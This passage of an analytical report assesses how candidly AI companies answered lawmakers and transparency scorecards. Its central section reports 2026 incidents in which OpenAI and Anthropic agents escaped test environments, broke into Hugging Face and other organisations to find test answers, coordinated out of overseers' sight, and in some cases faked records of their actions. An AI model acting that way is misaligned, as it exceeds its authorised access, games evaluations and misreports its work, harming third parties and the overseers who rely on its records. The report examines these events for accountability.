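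Altman's 2023 answer can be defended as literally true, because owning part of a fund is different from owning shares in the companies it invests in. But it was incomplete, because Kennedy was asking how Altman stood to gain. How much the omission matters depends on the size of the interest and whether OpenAI had already made it public. One former board member testified that the company's website had mentioned it "for as long as I can remember", according to Rude Vulture, a little-known site. If that is right, a Senate aide could have looked up what Altman left out, which makes deliberate concealment less likely.

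Altman may also profit from OpenAI through its business partners. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes a court exhibit listing his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, including $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy. Those values are from the end of 2025, so they do not show what he owned when he testified in 2023. Still, the question "Do you have equity in OpenAI?" is too narrow to cover holdings like these. A senator could have asked him to list every investment whose value depended on OpenAI's decisions.

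In sworn testimony, several former colleagues also attacked Altman's honesty. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. When a lawyer asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she said no. Altman disputed in court the claims that he had misled people, and the jury rejected Musk's claims, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Murati was describing a private conversation, so her testimony bears on Altman's general reliability, not on what he told Congress.

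There is less to compare from other AI labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified to the Senate in July 2023. Palazzolo's *Capitol Hill Stumps Anthropic on its Google Relationship* reports that the awkward subject was again money, this time the company's ties to Google. Questions about ownership can catch out an AI executive because other people can check the answers. A senator would find it much harder to check a claim about how safe an unreleased model is.

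### Nvidia's testimony in December 2026

The most extensive congressional questioning of an AI executive in 2026 concerned chips. US law restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and lawmakers suspected that middlemen were smuggling chips into the country from Nvidia, the largest supplier. They were also investigating the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence.

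Huang answered House members' questions behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December and testified to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he admitted to the senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. This was awkward for Nvidia, which wants to keep exporting, but he said the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, among companies that were not its direct customers.

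Huang defended Nvidia's own conduct more cautiously, saying it was his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them to China or would do so. To disprove this, an investigator would need to show that people at Nvidia suspected a particular customer, that the company sold to it anyway, and that Huang knew. The statement could be true even if many of Nvidia's customers were smugglers, and it does not address how hard the company tried to find out.

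The House investigators could check some of Huang's other answers against those of Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, whom they questioned for nine hours the day after Huang's interview. Paoletto (2026), in *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*, quotes the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, as saying that Teter's account contradicted Huang's. Mast also complained that Huang had often said he did not know or could not recall, even when asked who his company's clients were. Nvidia said that Teter's testimony "builds upon" Huang's.

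Mast's complaint about memory is the easier one for outsiders to assess. The head of a very large company may really not know about a particular sale, but he is more likely to know who its main customers are. CBS News' *Read the full transcript of Jensen Huang's closed-door interview with House committees* (2026) shows which kind of question Huang failed to answer. Readers would also need Teter's full transcript to judge whether the two men really disagreed.

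Several lawmakers have accused Huang of dishonesty. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing him of repeatedly lying to the public and investors. Representative John Moolenaar said that Huang "certainly didn't tell us the whole truth", a quote that ABC News (2026) used as the title of its report. Huang maintains that his statements were truthful, and a Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. The accusations come from politicians of both parties, so they are not simply partisan, but they do not prove that Huang was dishonest.

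Investigators may later be able to compare Huang's answers with Nvidia's internal messages, because the Senate committee's chair, Tim Scott, said he would demand that the company preserve all its records on the matter. The committee could also check Huang's beliefs against location data. Nvidia has developed software to help identify where its chips are, although Huang said that some customers and countries might not accept it.

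### How committees shape the answers

The Nvidia hearing also drew complaints about the senators. A SpaceX executive wrote that the witness "barely gets a word in", according to Open Magazine's *Elon Musk Calls Jensen Huang's Senate Hearing 'Fake'* (2026). Musk, who runs SpaceX, agreed and said politicians were "looking for soundbites". Both men have an interest in how Congress treats technology executives, but researchers have also found that committees use hearings for more than gathering facts.

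*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) compiles records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Government officials made up about a quarter of the witnesses. Companies, trade associations and farm groups together made up about 17%, and universities and think tanks about 8%.

To compare what witnesses contributed, Ban and colleagues counted the words in House transcripts that are associated with analysis. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups the lowest. In testimony of average length (1,923 words), officials used only about 32 more of them than private citizens did. Like a count of citations, this measure doesn't show whether testimony is true.

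According to research on committee invitations, a committee exploring a subject without a bill invites relatively more officials, academics and think tanks. Once it has a bill to promote, it turns more to trade associations, unions and other membership groups, whose support or opposition matters politically. A company's representative is therefore likely to appear alongside different witnesses, and face different questions, depending on how far the chair has already made up their mind.

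Congress has also reduced its own ability to find experts. In 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology. Ban and colleagues found that the committees that relied most on Congress's in-house information invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses afterward. Without these witnesses, members are less likely to notice when an executive's answer depends on an unusual definition.

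Two hearings on AI show how the choice of witnesses can matter. In July 2023 Amodei testified alongside Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who could challenge his technical claims. In May 2025 Altman appeared with executives from Microsoft and two suppliers of AI computing, AMD and CoreWeave, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". All four urged a hands-off approach, and Fortune described the lawmakers as largely friendly. Altman may have been sincere, but the committee had asked four companies with similar interests how America could win, and their answers were mostly opinions and forecasts. To learn what a lab's safety tests have found, a committee needs to ask for the results and invite someone who can tell whether any are missing.

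## The 2026 questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into other systems

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. Anthropic's models attacked three organisations, which the company did not name. They were able to do so because a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

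Lawmakers then sent both companies numbered questions, and both replied in writing. Evidence that could be used to check OpenAI's reply appeared within weeks, whereas some of the tobacco industry's documents took decades to become public. Much less independent evidence has appeared about Anthropic.

### The disclosures and the first requests

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder, probably an autonomous AI agent, had got into its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. On 28 July it added that the models had compromised accounts at other services, according to a bipartisan letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) posted online. OpenAI had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face had already published an account of the intrusion and, according to the state attorneys general, reported it to the FBI.

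Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI's first statement. Willison (2026), in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, quotes Anthropic's finding that six of 141,006 test runs were involved in three incidents. The earliest dated from April. The organisations attacked were apparently unaware of the incidents, so Anthropic volunteered more than OpenAI had. But OpenAI's disclosure had raised the chance that someone else would find them, because Irregular tested models for both companies.

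The first congressional request came on 31 July, when the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. Briefings usually leave no public record to check.

Fifteen state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter on 3 August, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026), asking it to stop this kind of test and preserve 11 categories of records. One category covered concerns or complaints about safeguards in model testing, including calls for more human monitoring. OpenAI could preserve the records without revealing their contents. The demand still protects evidence, because if a lawsuit followed, a court could penalise OpenAI for having destroyed relevant records.

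### What the House Democrats asked

On 10 August, Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led groups of lawmakers in writing to the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026), 29 lawmakers signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic. The lawmakers asked each company to publish its detailed logs of what the agents did and to answer numbered questions by 24 August. As members of the minority party, they could not compel a reply.

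The letter to OpenAI, released by Rep. Casar's office (2026), contained 23 questions. Most concerned facts that the company held and outsiders did not, such as when it learned of the attack and how often its models had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year. The last question was what OpenAI still did not know. This was shrewd, because a company that has to list what it does not know will find it harder to blame ignorance when it leaves other questions unanswered.

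Anthropic received 17 questions in a letter that Rep. Casar's office (2026) also released. The company had classed the incidents as operational failures, not failures of the models' values, because the models wrongly believed that the internet they could reach was simulated. The published evidence for that belief appeared to be the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked. In one question, the lawmakers pointed out that an Anthropic paper had found such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour, and asked whether the company had tested in any other way whether the models held that belief.

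The letters also had weaknesses. OpenAI was sent 23 questions, which included 33 lettered parts, and two weeks was a short time to answer them all accurately. Each company had to say whether it would "guarantee" that nothing similar would happen again, which no company could honestly do. When several questions share one number, a company can answer the easiest and appear to have answered them all.

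### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It referred the lawmakers to a conference presentation, a 26 August blog post, and reports by Hugging Face, the software company JFrog and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient" in a reply and listed what he thought was missing.

The table relies on Casar's letter, OpenAI's other disclosures and press accounts of the reply. Casar was looking for gaps and did not claim to list them all, so questions missing from the table may have received full or partial answers.

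| What the lawmakers asked for (question) | Result | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| The logs | Declined; no reason reported | Supervised access for outside investigators |
| Timeline, and what data the models took (1) | Partly answered | Detailed dates in the linked reports, but no account of what became of the stolen data and credentials |
| How often models reached the internet without permission (4) | Partly answered | A footnote mentioning earlier activities in May and June, without a count |
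| Steps to prevent a repeat (7) | Partly answered | Plans for automated shutdown, but nothing on a guarantee or on self-improving AI |
| The agents' instructions and scoring rules (12) | Partly answered | Descriptions in the linked reports, but not the originals |
| Whether it had paused training (19) | Partly answered | A public statement that it had held its largest planned training run |
| Earlier cases of disconnected monitoring (8) | Not addressed | Nothing |
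| How it had classified the models' risks, and when (11) | Not addressed | Nothing |
| How often models exceeded their limits in the past year (13) | Not addressed | Nothing |
| Whether it had found every unauthorised action (18) | Not addressed | Nothing |
| Whether it had told law enforcement or any agency (21) | Not addressed | No agency named |

Casar judges OpenAI too harshly on the attack itself. The reports OpenAI linked to contained many embarrassing details. Roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through a message board they improvised on OpenAI's infrastructure, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some faked records of their actions. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued both times. Casar cites these facts against the company, but he knew them because OpenAI and the investigators it let in had published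 them.

Referring a lawmaker to a public report is also a fair way to answer a question, provided the report contains the answer. It saves time and gives everyone the same account. But the reader has to search several documents to discover that none of them covers, for example, the disconnected monitoring.

Casar has a stronger case on matters beyond that one attack. OpenAI must have known how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, its own policy on dangerous capabilities, and whether it had informed a government agency, so it could have answered both questions without further investigation. Counting every time a model had exceeded its limits would have taken more work, and OpenAI may not have had a count. If it didn't, the candid answer would have been to say so and give the cases it knew about.

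The lawmakers learned little from the most widely reported item in OpenAI's reply, its plans for automated shutdown. Reuters put the plans in its headline, *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), but OpenAI had already described them in its own report, as The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points out. For now, the system depends on staff. When an automated alert comes in, they have half an hour to rule out a false alarm, and if they can't, they halt whatever the agents are doing.

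The refusal to release the logs is harder to judge. Neither Casar's letter nor The Next Web's account gives OpenAI's reason. One obvious possibility is that logs of a successful attack may contain passwords, other people's data and details of unrepaired security flaws. That would justify withholding some of the logs from the public, but OpenAI could still have offered to show them to congressional staff in private or to publish a redacted version.

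### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic met the 24 August deadline. Casar (2026) also called its response insufficient, saying it had not fully answered most of the questions. The next table is also based on his letter. "Incomplete" means that he said the company had not fully answered the question but did not say how much it had provided.

| What the lawmakers asked for (question) | Result | What Anthropic provided |
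|---|---|---|
| The logs | Declined; no reason reported | Nothing in their place, though it planned an outside review |
| When the incidents happened and how it found them (1) | Answered, at least in the main | The earliest was in April, and it began its review on 23 July |
| The models' instructions and reasoning (9) | Partly answered | A description of one model's reasoning |
| Whether these were the only incidents (13) | Partly answered | The number of runs reviewed, but not which models or dates they covered |
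| Whether it had tested the models' supposed belief (16) | Partly answered | A mention of follow-up experiments, with few results |
| Its rules for reporting incidents (14) | Incomplete | Not reported |
| How a model had tried to obtain money (15) | Incomplete | Not reported |
| What it still did not know (17) | Incomplete | Not reported |
| Whether anyone had warned it (4) | Not addressed | Nothing |
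| Guarantees and self-improving AI (7) | Not addressed | Nothing |
| How often models exceeded their limits in the past year (10) | Not addressed | Nothing |

Casar's letter to Anthropic identifies gaps in the company's answers to nine of 17 questions, and his letter to OpenAI identifies gaps in nine of 23. By that rough measure, OpenAI's reply was more complete, mainly because OpenAI could cite a detailed technical report and Anthropic could not.

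Anthropic's disclosures include facts that weaken its explanation. It told the lawmakers that one model, Mythos 5, had "correctly identified" that a planned step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real. The model then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic had also admitted in July that an older model sometimes continued its attack after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet. A company trying only to protect its image would probably have left both facts out.

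By contrast, nobody outside the company could check its assurance that the safeguards on its public models "would have prevented" the behaviour. Doing so would require the logs or permission to rerun the tests with the safeguards on. The assurance may well be true, but lawmakers had no more reason to rely on it than on any other from an interested party.

Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for leaving some questions open. It had agreed to an independent review by METR, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access". Anthropic might sensibly wait for that review before explaining why the models acted as they did. But it did not need METR to find out which dates its 141,006 runs covered or what its own rules were on reporting incidents, and its reply on those points was less candid than it could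 easily have been.

Neither company answered the question about the past year, which was probably the most valuable one for lawmakers. The reassuringly low rate of three incidents in 141,006 runs comes from cybersecurity tests, so it does not show how often models exceed their limits when a company's own staff use them for everyday work. Lawmakers could not tell from either reply whether such incidents were rare accidents or a routine problem.

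### The September letters

Three senators asked OpenAI for information in September. On 9 September Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, sent the company seven questions to answer by 24 September. He cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts left on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had apparently been using the site to communicate for weeks.

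This discovery helps check the August reply, because several of the House questions should have brought it out. The lawmakers had asked how often models reached the internet without permission, and whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorised action. Blumenthal wrote that the researchers' account suggests OpenAI knew of the German site by June and took steps to cut off access. If OpenAI did know, it left the site out of its reply, unless the footnote's mention of "earlier training and evaluation activities" referred to it. If OpenAI did not know, its monitoring failed, and the reply was incomplete but not dishonest.

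Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had restricted the outside investigators. Casar had written that METR and Redwood got six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI gave them data covering only one week. The accounts conflict, perhaps because someone confused the length of the visit with the period the data covered. Either way, the investigators could not examine what the agents did in May, when they first got onto the internet. METR listed whether the attack was part of a broader pattern as an open question.

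The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation as chair of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. Solender and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that he asked OpenAI 16 questions, requested a wide range of documents and set a deadline of 1 October. Hawley's request carries more weight than the House Democrats' letters because the false-statements law applies to his investigation but probably not to their letters.

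Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details from its report. Redaction is frustrating but more open than omission, because readers can see that something is missing and ask for it. Much of his case rested on OpenAI's admissions. He called it "reckless" to keep testing after researchers knew the agents were misbehaving, and The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* notes that the evidence for this came from OpenAI's account.

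A third senator, the Democrat Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models themselves. In ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), a company spokesperson responded that OpenAI had investigated extensively and "published a detailed report". That was true, but Hawley had already read the report and wrote partly because of its gaps.

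### The employees' warnings

On 29 September The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had warned top executives months before the attack. They wrote in emails that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees told the newspaper that no extra security measures followed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article.

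The reporters had seen the messages, so the warnings are documented. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends more on the employees' word. Yang (2026), in a Chinese summary of the article for DoNews, reports a spokesperson's general response that OpenAI takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

Twenty House Democrats took this up in a letter of 29 October, which also concerned three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they wrote that the 31 August reply had not mentioned the employees' warnings. In question 6 of the August letter, lawmakers had asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned it of the risk of "such an incident" and, if so, what it had done and why that had not been enough. The reply therefore omitted information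 they had requested.

A lawmaker asking about warnings would plainly want to know that staff had told executives the monitoring was inadequate. Weak monitoring was a large part of what went wrong, since the agents were loose for days before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI could argue that emails about weak monitoring are not warnings of "such an incident", because the employees did not predict that agents would escape and attack another company, but this is a narrow reading of the question.

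It is also possible that whoever drafted the reply had never seen the emails. According to staff cited in Yang's summary, OpenAI's president and its head of information security handle most daily security decisions, and Altman is not deeply involved. But top executives had received and answered the warnings, so the company knew about them even if the drafter did not. Four weeks before OpenAI replied, the attorneys general had also told it to preserve any complaints about safeguards in testing, which gave its lawyers good reason to look for such emails.

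How serious the omission was depends on whether and how OpenAI answered question 6. If it denied having had any warnings, the emails show that the denial was false or, on the narrow reading, at least misleading. If it skipped the question, that should have looked bad. OpenAI may have given some kind of answer, because Casar complained that Anthropic had ignored question 6 but did not list it among the gaps in OpenAI's reply.

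OpenAI's answer to question 6 may have been the admission in its 26 August report that an internal team noticed the agents' unauthorised communication in late May but nobody escalated the matter. If so, OpenAI disclosed selectively, telling lawmakers about a warning sign that never reached executives and leaving out a warning that did. The missed escalation suggests a fault in procedure, while the omitted warning suggests that executives put the release date first.

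No comparable evidence has come out about Anthropic. The company did not say whether anyone had warned it, which could mean that it had received warnings, had none to report or had not looked. Casar asked again on 2 September, with questions that are harder to avoid. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July, whether the companies had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

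### Where the facts came from

Casar gave both companies until 15 September to complete their answers, and the October letter set OpenAI a deadline of 13 November to answer 11 further sets of questions. No reply to either request appears to have become public by 6 December. The companies may have replied in private, but at the end of October the lawmakers were still criticising OpenAI's 31 August reply, which suggests OpenAI had not sent them a fuller one by then.

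The main facts about the incidents came out in other ways.

| Fact | Who made it public | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder, probably an AI agent, broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| The intruder was OpenAI's | OpenAI | 21 July |
| Monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier OpenAI tests | Reuters, from unnamed sources | 24 July |
| Claude models had attacked three organisations | Anthropic | 30 July |
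| Models from both companies took unauthorised actions in British government tests | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August |
| About 1,200 OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another | OpenAI and outside investigators | 26 August |
| An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication in May | OpenAI | 26 August |
| Agents had posted nearly 20,000 messages on a German website | Outside researchers | By 9 September |
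| Employees had warned OpenAI's executives | Two employees, through the *New York Times* | 29 September |

None of these facts first became public in a reply to a lawmaker. The letters may have had some effect, since OpenAI published its technical report 16 days after the House Democrats wrote. But OpenAI had already presented its findings at a security conference on 6 August, so it may have planned the report anyway.

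OpenAI also continued to publish on its own schedule. On the day of the October letter, it announced that its new monitoring system, when run on a replay of the attack, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The announcement is relevant to question 5 of the August letter, in which lawmakers asked when OpenAI could have halted the attack, and is also good publicity for the new system.

The companies disclosed more about what their models had done than about what their managers had known. OpenAI described the agents' behaviour at length, but journalists and their sources revealed the disconnected monitoring and the emails to executives. The admission about the team in May is a partial exception. This pattern fits the companies' incentives, because a machine's strange act is easier to present as an accident than an executive's decision.

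Later reports also partly answer the question about the past year that OpenAI left blank. Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Yang's summary of the *New York Times* article mentions more than ten incidents involving OpenAI's systems, including attempts to break into US government websites. These accounts do not cover a defined period or use the lawmakers' definition, so they cannot replace the count Casar asked for. But they suggest that the number was well above zero, and that OpenAI knew of cases it could have listed.

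## Questionnaires and scorecards run by researchers and campaign groups

The House Democrats sent OpenAI and Anthropic different lists of questions, so it is hard to say which company was more candid. Researchers and campaign groups have even less power over a company than legislators do, but they can ask every company in an industry the same questions and publish the results side by side.

### How a scorecard puts pressure on a company

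Fixed questions make a missing answer easy to notice, especially when a company's rivals have all answered the same question. A published score also gives journalists and customers something to quote, and naming the companies that did not reply gives companies some reason to respond.

The pressure works through people the company wants to please. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) reports that some AI developers took part in the scorecard because customers had asked how transparent the products were. A company whose customers don't ask has less reason to take part.

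The consequences of refusing also depend on how the organisers treat it, since readers do not always hold silence against a firm. In 2025 the same project asked 23 companies for a report. xAI did not write one, so the researchers scored it on public information and gave it 14 out of 100. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia also declined but received no score, which is a much milder penalty. One company's excuse was that it was not really an AI developer, and another's was that its team was too busy.

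### Three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. The index, led by researchers at Stanford, has 100 yes-or-no indicators for each developer's main model and gives one point for each "yes". The indicators concern what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. Two researchers score every indicator separately and settle their disagreements. The developer can then contest the result.

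| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | Researchers searched public information | Developers wrote reports | Seven developers wrote reports; researchers searched for the other six |
| Developers asked for a report | None | 19 | 23 |
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | New set of 100, with nine unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
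| Lowest and highest score | 12 and 54 | 33 and 85 | 14 and 95 |

The average score rose by 21 points and then fell by 17. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the fall as the loss of earlier progress. But the method changed every time, so the rise and fall reflect changes in measurement as well as changes in what companies did.

### Method or conduct?

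The average score rose by 21 points in 2024, but the eight developers in both editions improved by an average of 19, so about two points of the rise came from a change in who took part. Facts that developers had never published before added 14.2 points to the 2024 average. The remaining rise of roughly five points came from other sources, such as better documentation for newer models and public facts that the researchers had missed in 2023.

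The 14.2 points reflect both how the researchers collected information and how the companies behaved. The public gained new facts, but companies supplied them because the researchers had sent them a form. Three developers help separate the two effects because the researchers scored them on the same model both times. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75, Meta from 54 to 60, and OpenAI by one point. AI21 had more room to improve, but Meta and OpenAI also had more than 45 points left to gain. Every company could use the form to disclose more, but they differed greatly in how far they did so.

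The fall in 2025 is due even more to a change in which firms were scored. The table uses the published scores to show how the average changed from one edition to the next.

| Group | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| The nine of them that researchers scored again, in 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The nine plus four newcomers in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

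About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The newcomers were Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, and none scored above 32.

The remaining six points are not a clean measure of conduct either, partly because Wan and colleagues had made the test harder. Under the old rules, a developer could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, whereas the new rules require a list of the capabilities it deliberately trained for. Anthropic and Mistral also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores of the seven developers that wrote reports in both years fell by less than two points on average, but individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

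Who writes the report affects the score because researchers cannot find what a company has never published. In 2025, reports that the researchers prepared scored about half as much as those that companies prepared. Wan and colleagues tested whether access alone explained the gap, using six indicators that depend on material anyone can find, such as published terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of 6 on these indicators and the others averaged 3.5, so the companies that took part were probably also more open to begin with.

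Persistence can also raise a company's score. After seeing their first scores, companies sent corrections and clarifications on about 19 indicators each, and the average final score was almost ten points higher than the first. AI21 gained 19 points at this stage. Many of these changes may have corrected real mistakes, but companies with staff to spare for a long email exchange have an advantage.

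### What companies disclosed, and what they later left out

In 2024 developers released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, or 233 items in all. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed its model's chips, energy use and carbon emissions. AI21 published its first model card, a standard document describing a model and its limits. Six developers disclosed new facts about how much computing power they used.

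Some of the new information was easy to give. The largest share concerned data labour, meaning the people who write or label training examples, and much of that was developers stating that they had not used outside workers. OpenAI disclosed something new on only one of the 100 indicators. It said candidly that it had withdrawn a tool for spotting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, which implied that it could not detect text from GPT-4.

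A scorecard can also get companies to disclose facts on a sensitive subject. Most of the US developers had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models from theft. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier review of 16 companies with such commitments, which found that 11 had published nothing about these protections by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 developers described their protections, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so the size of the index's effect can't be measured by comparing these figures.

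Other facts disappeared between 2024 and 2025:

- AI21 had given the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens), its computing power and its energy use, but gave none of these for its new model.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, but named nobody in 2025.
- Meta had said how many chips it used, but now gave only their type and total running time.
- OpenAI had explained how it caught and punished misuse of GPT-4, but the equivalent document for its o3 model said far less.

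The facts about older models are still public, but the companies stopped publishing such facts for newer ones. As a result, outsiders can't follow trends in energy use or training data from one model to the next. These cases are better evidence of declining openness than the fall in the average, because they compare the same company on the same question.

The refusals became more explicit. Anthropic used one standard sentence for 27 indicators, stating that the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly". Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 33 indicators, and Google on 30. Google sometimes gave specific reasons, for example that details of its training data could help someone poison the data. An explicit refusal is more useful than a blank, because the reader learns that the company is withholding the answer rather than unaware of it. The 2025 rules make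 a similar distinction, allowing a company to earn a point by saying that it lacks a fact and naming the supplier that has it.

Fewer companies now take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025. The 2025 invitation went to more companies, but all seven that agreed had also agreed in 2024.

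### Why the large labs sit in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. In 2025 they scored between 31 and 46. IBM, Writer and AI21 scored much higher, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored much lower.

Wan and colleagues suggest that large labs want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' answers. The labs also have similar reasons for secrecy. Several AI developers face copyright lawsuits over training data, and rivals could learn from details of how a lab builds its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for what went into their models, while IBM earned all 34.

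IBM, by contrast, sells mainly to businesses, which ask more questions because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on another company's model. IBM also estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, a small sum by the standards of the leading labs, so a rival could probably learn less of value from it and IBM would lose less by disclosing. But having business customers does not guarantee openness, since Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

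Developers tended to disclose favourable facts, which the middle scores don't show. Twelve of the 13 developers published test results on what their models could do, but only four published results on risks when they released the model. Strong capability results help sell a model, and a bad risk result may help somebody sue its maker. Readers could also trust the capability results too much, because no developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without being more capable.

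The researchers also have industry ties. Stanford's centre has partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of the project's leaders took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose both facts and state that the partnerships did not affect the scoring. They publish each company's report and the reason for every point, so a sceptic can rescore IBM without relying on that assurance.

### The AI Safety Index survey

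The Future of Life Institute grades conduct as well as disclosure. Its 2026 survey, which supplements public information, had 16 questions on whistleblowing, six on safety tests by outsiders before a model's release, three on the use of models inside the company, and nine on safety plans and teams. Most were multiple choice. The institute emailed the survey on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the July disclosures about agents that had attacked other organisations.

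Five of the nine companies replied to the institute's questionnaire: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. xAI did not, for the first time since the series began in 2024. The count overstates how much the companies told the institute, because Google DeepMind and Z.ai said their whistleblowing policies had not changed since the previous year, which let them skip the rest of the largest block of questions.

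All five companies that replied scored higher than the four that did not, although Z.ai (0.88 on a scale where an A is worth 4) only narrowly beat Alibaba (0.87). xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh. Unravelling predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because the answers gave reviewers more good practice to credit. The published grades don't show which explanation is right. Seven experts weighed the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a company cannot work out how much a blank answer will lower its grade.

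The institute's position may affect who responds. It campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company that opposes such a ban may see no point in helping a campaigner grade it, while one that advertises its caution can expect better publicity. The replies therefore probably come disproportionately from companies that already present themselves as safe, and from companies with staff whose job is to answer such letters.

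### What the survey answers reveal and avoid

Some answers are awkward for the company that gave them. The institute asked whether outside experts had tested the company's latest model before its own staff began using it widely. OpenAI chose the option "External safety tests were completed after broad internal deployment." This was an important admission because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did within weeks.

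Another question was whether a written policy obliged the company to tell outside authorities when a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI replied that there was "no written requirement to notify any external body". Google DeepMind quoted its safety framework, under which "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this helps safety and protects proprietary information. Google's answer commits the company to very little, although it sounds better. OpenAI's answer is easier to use because an official who reads it knows that no notice is guaranteed.

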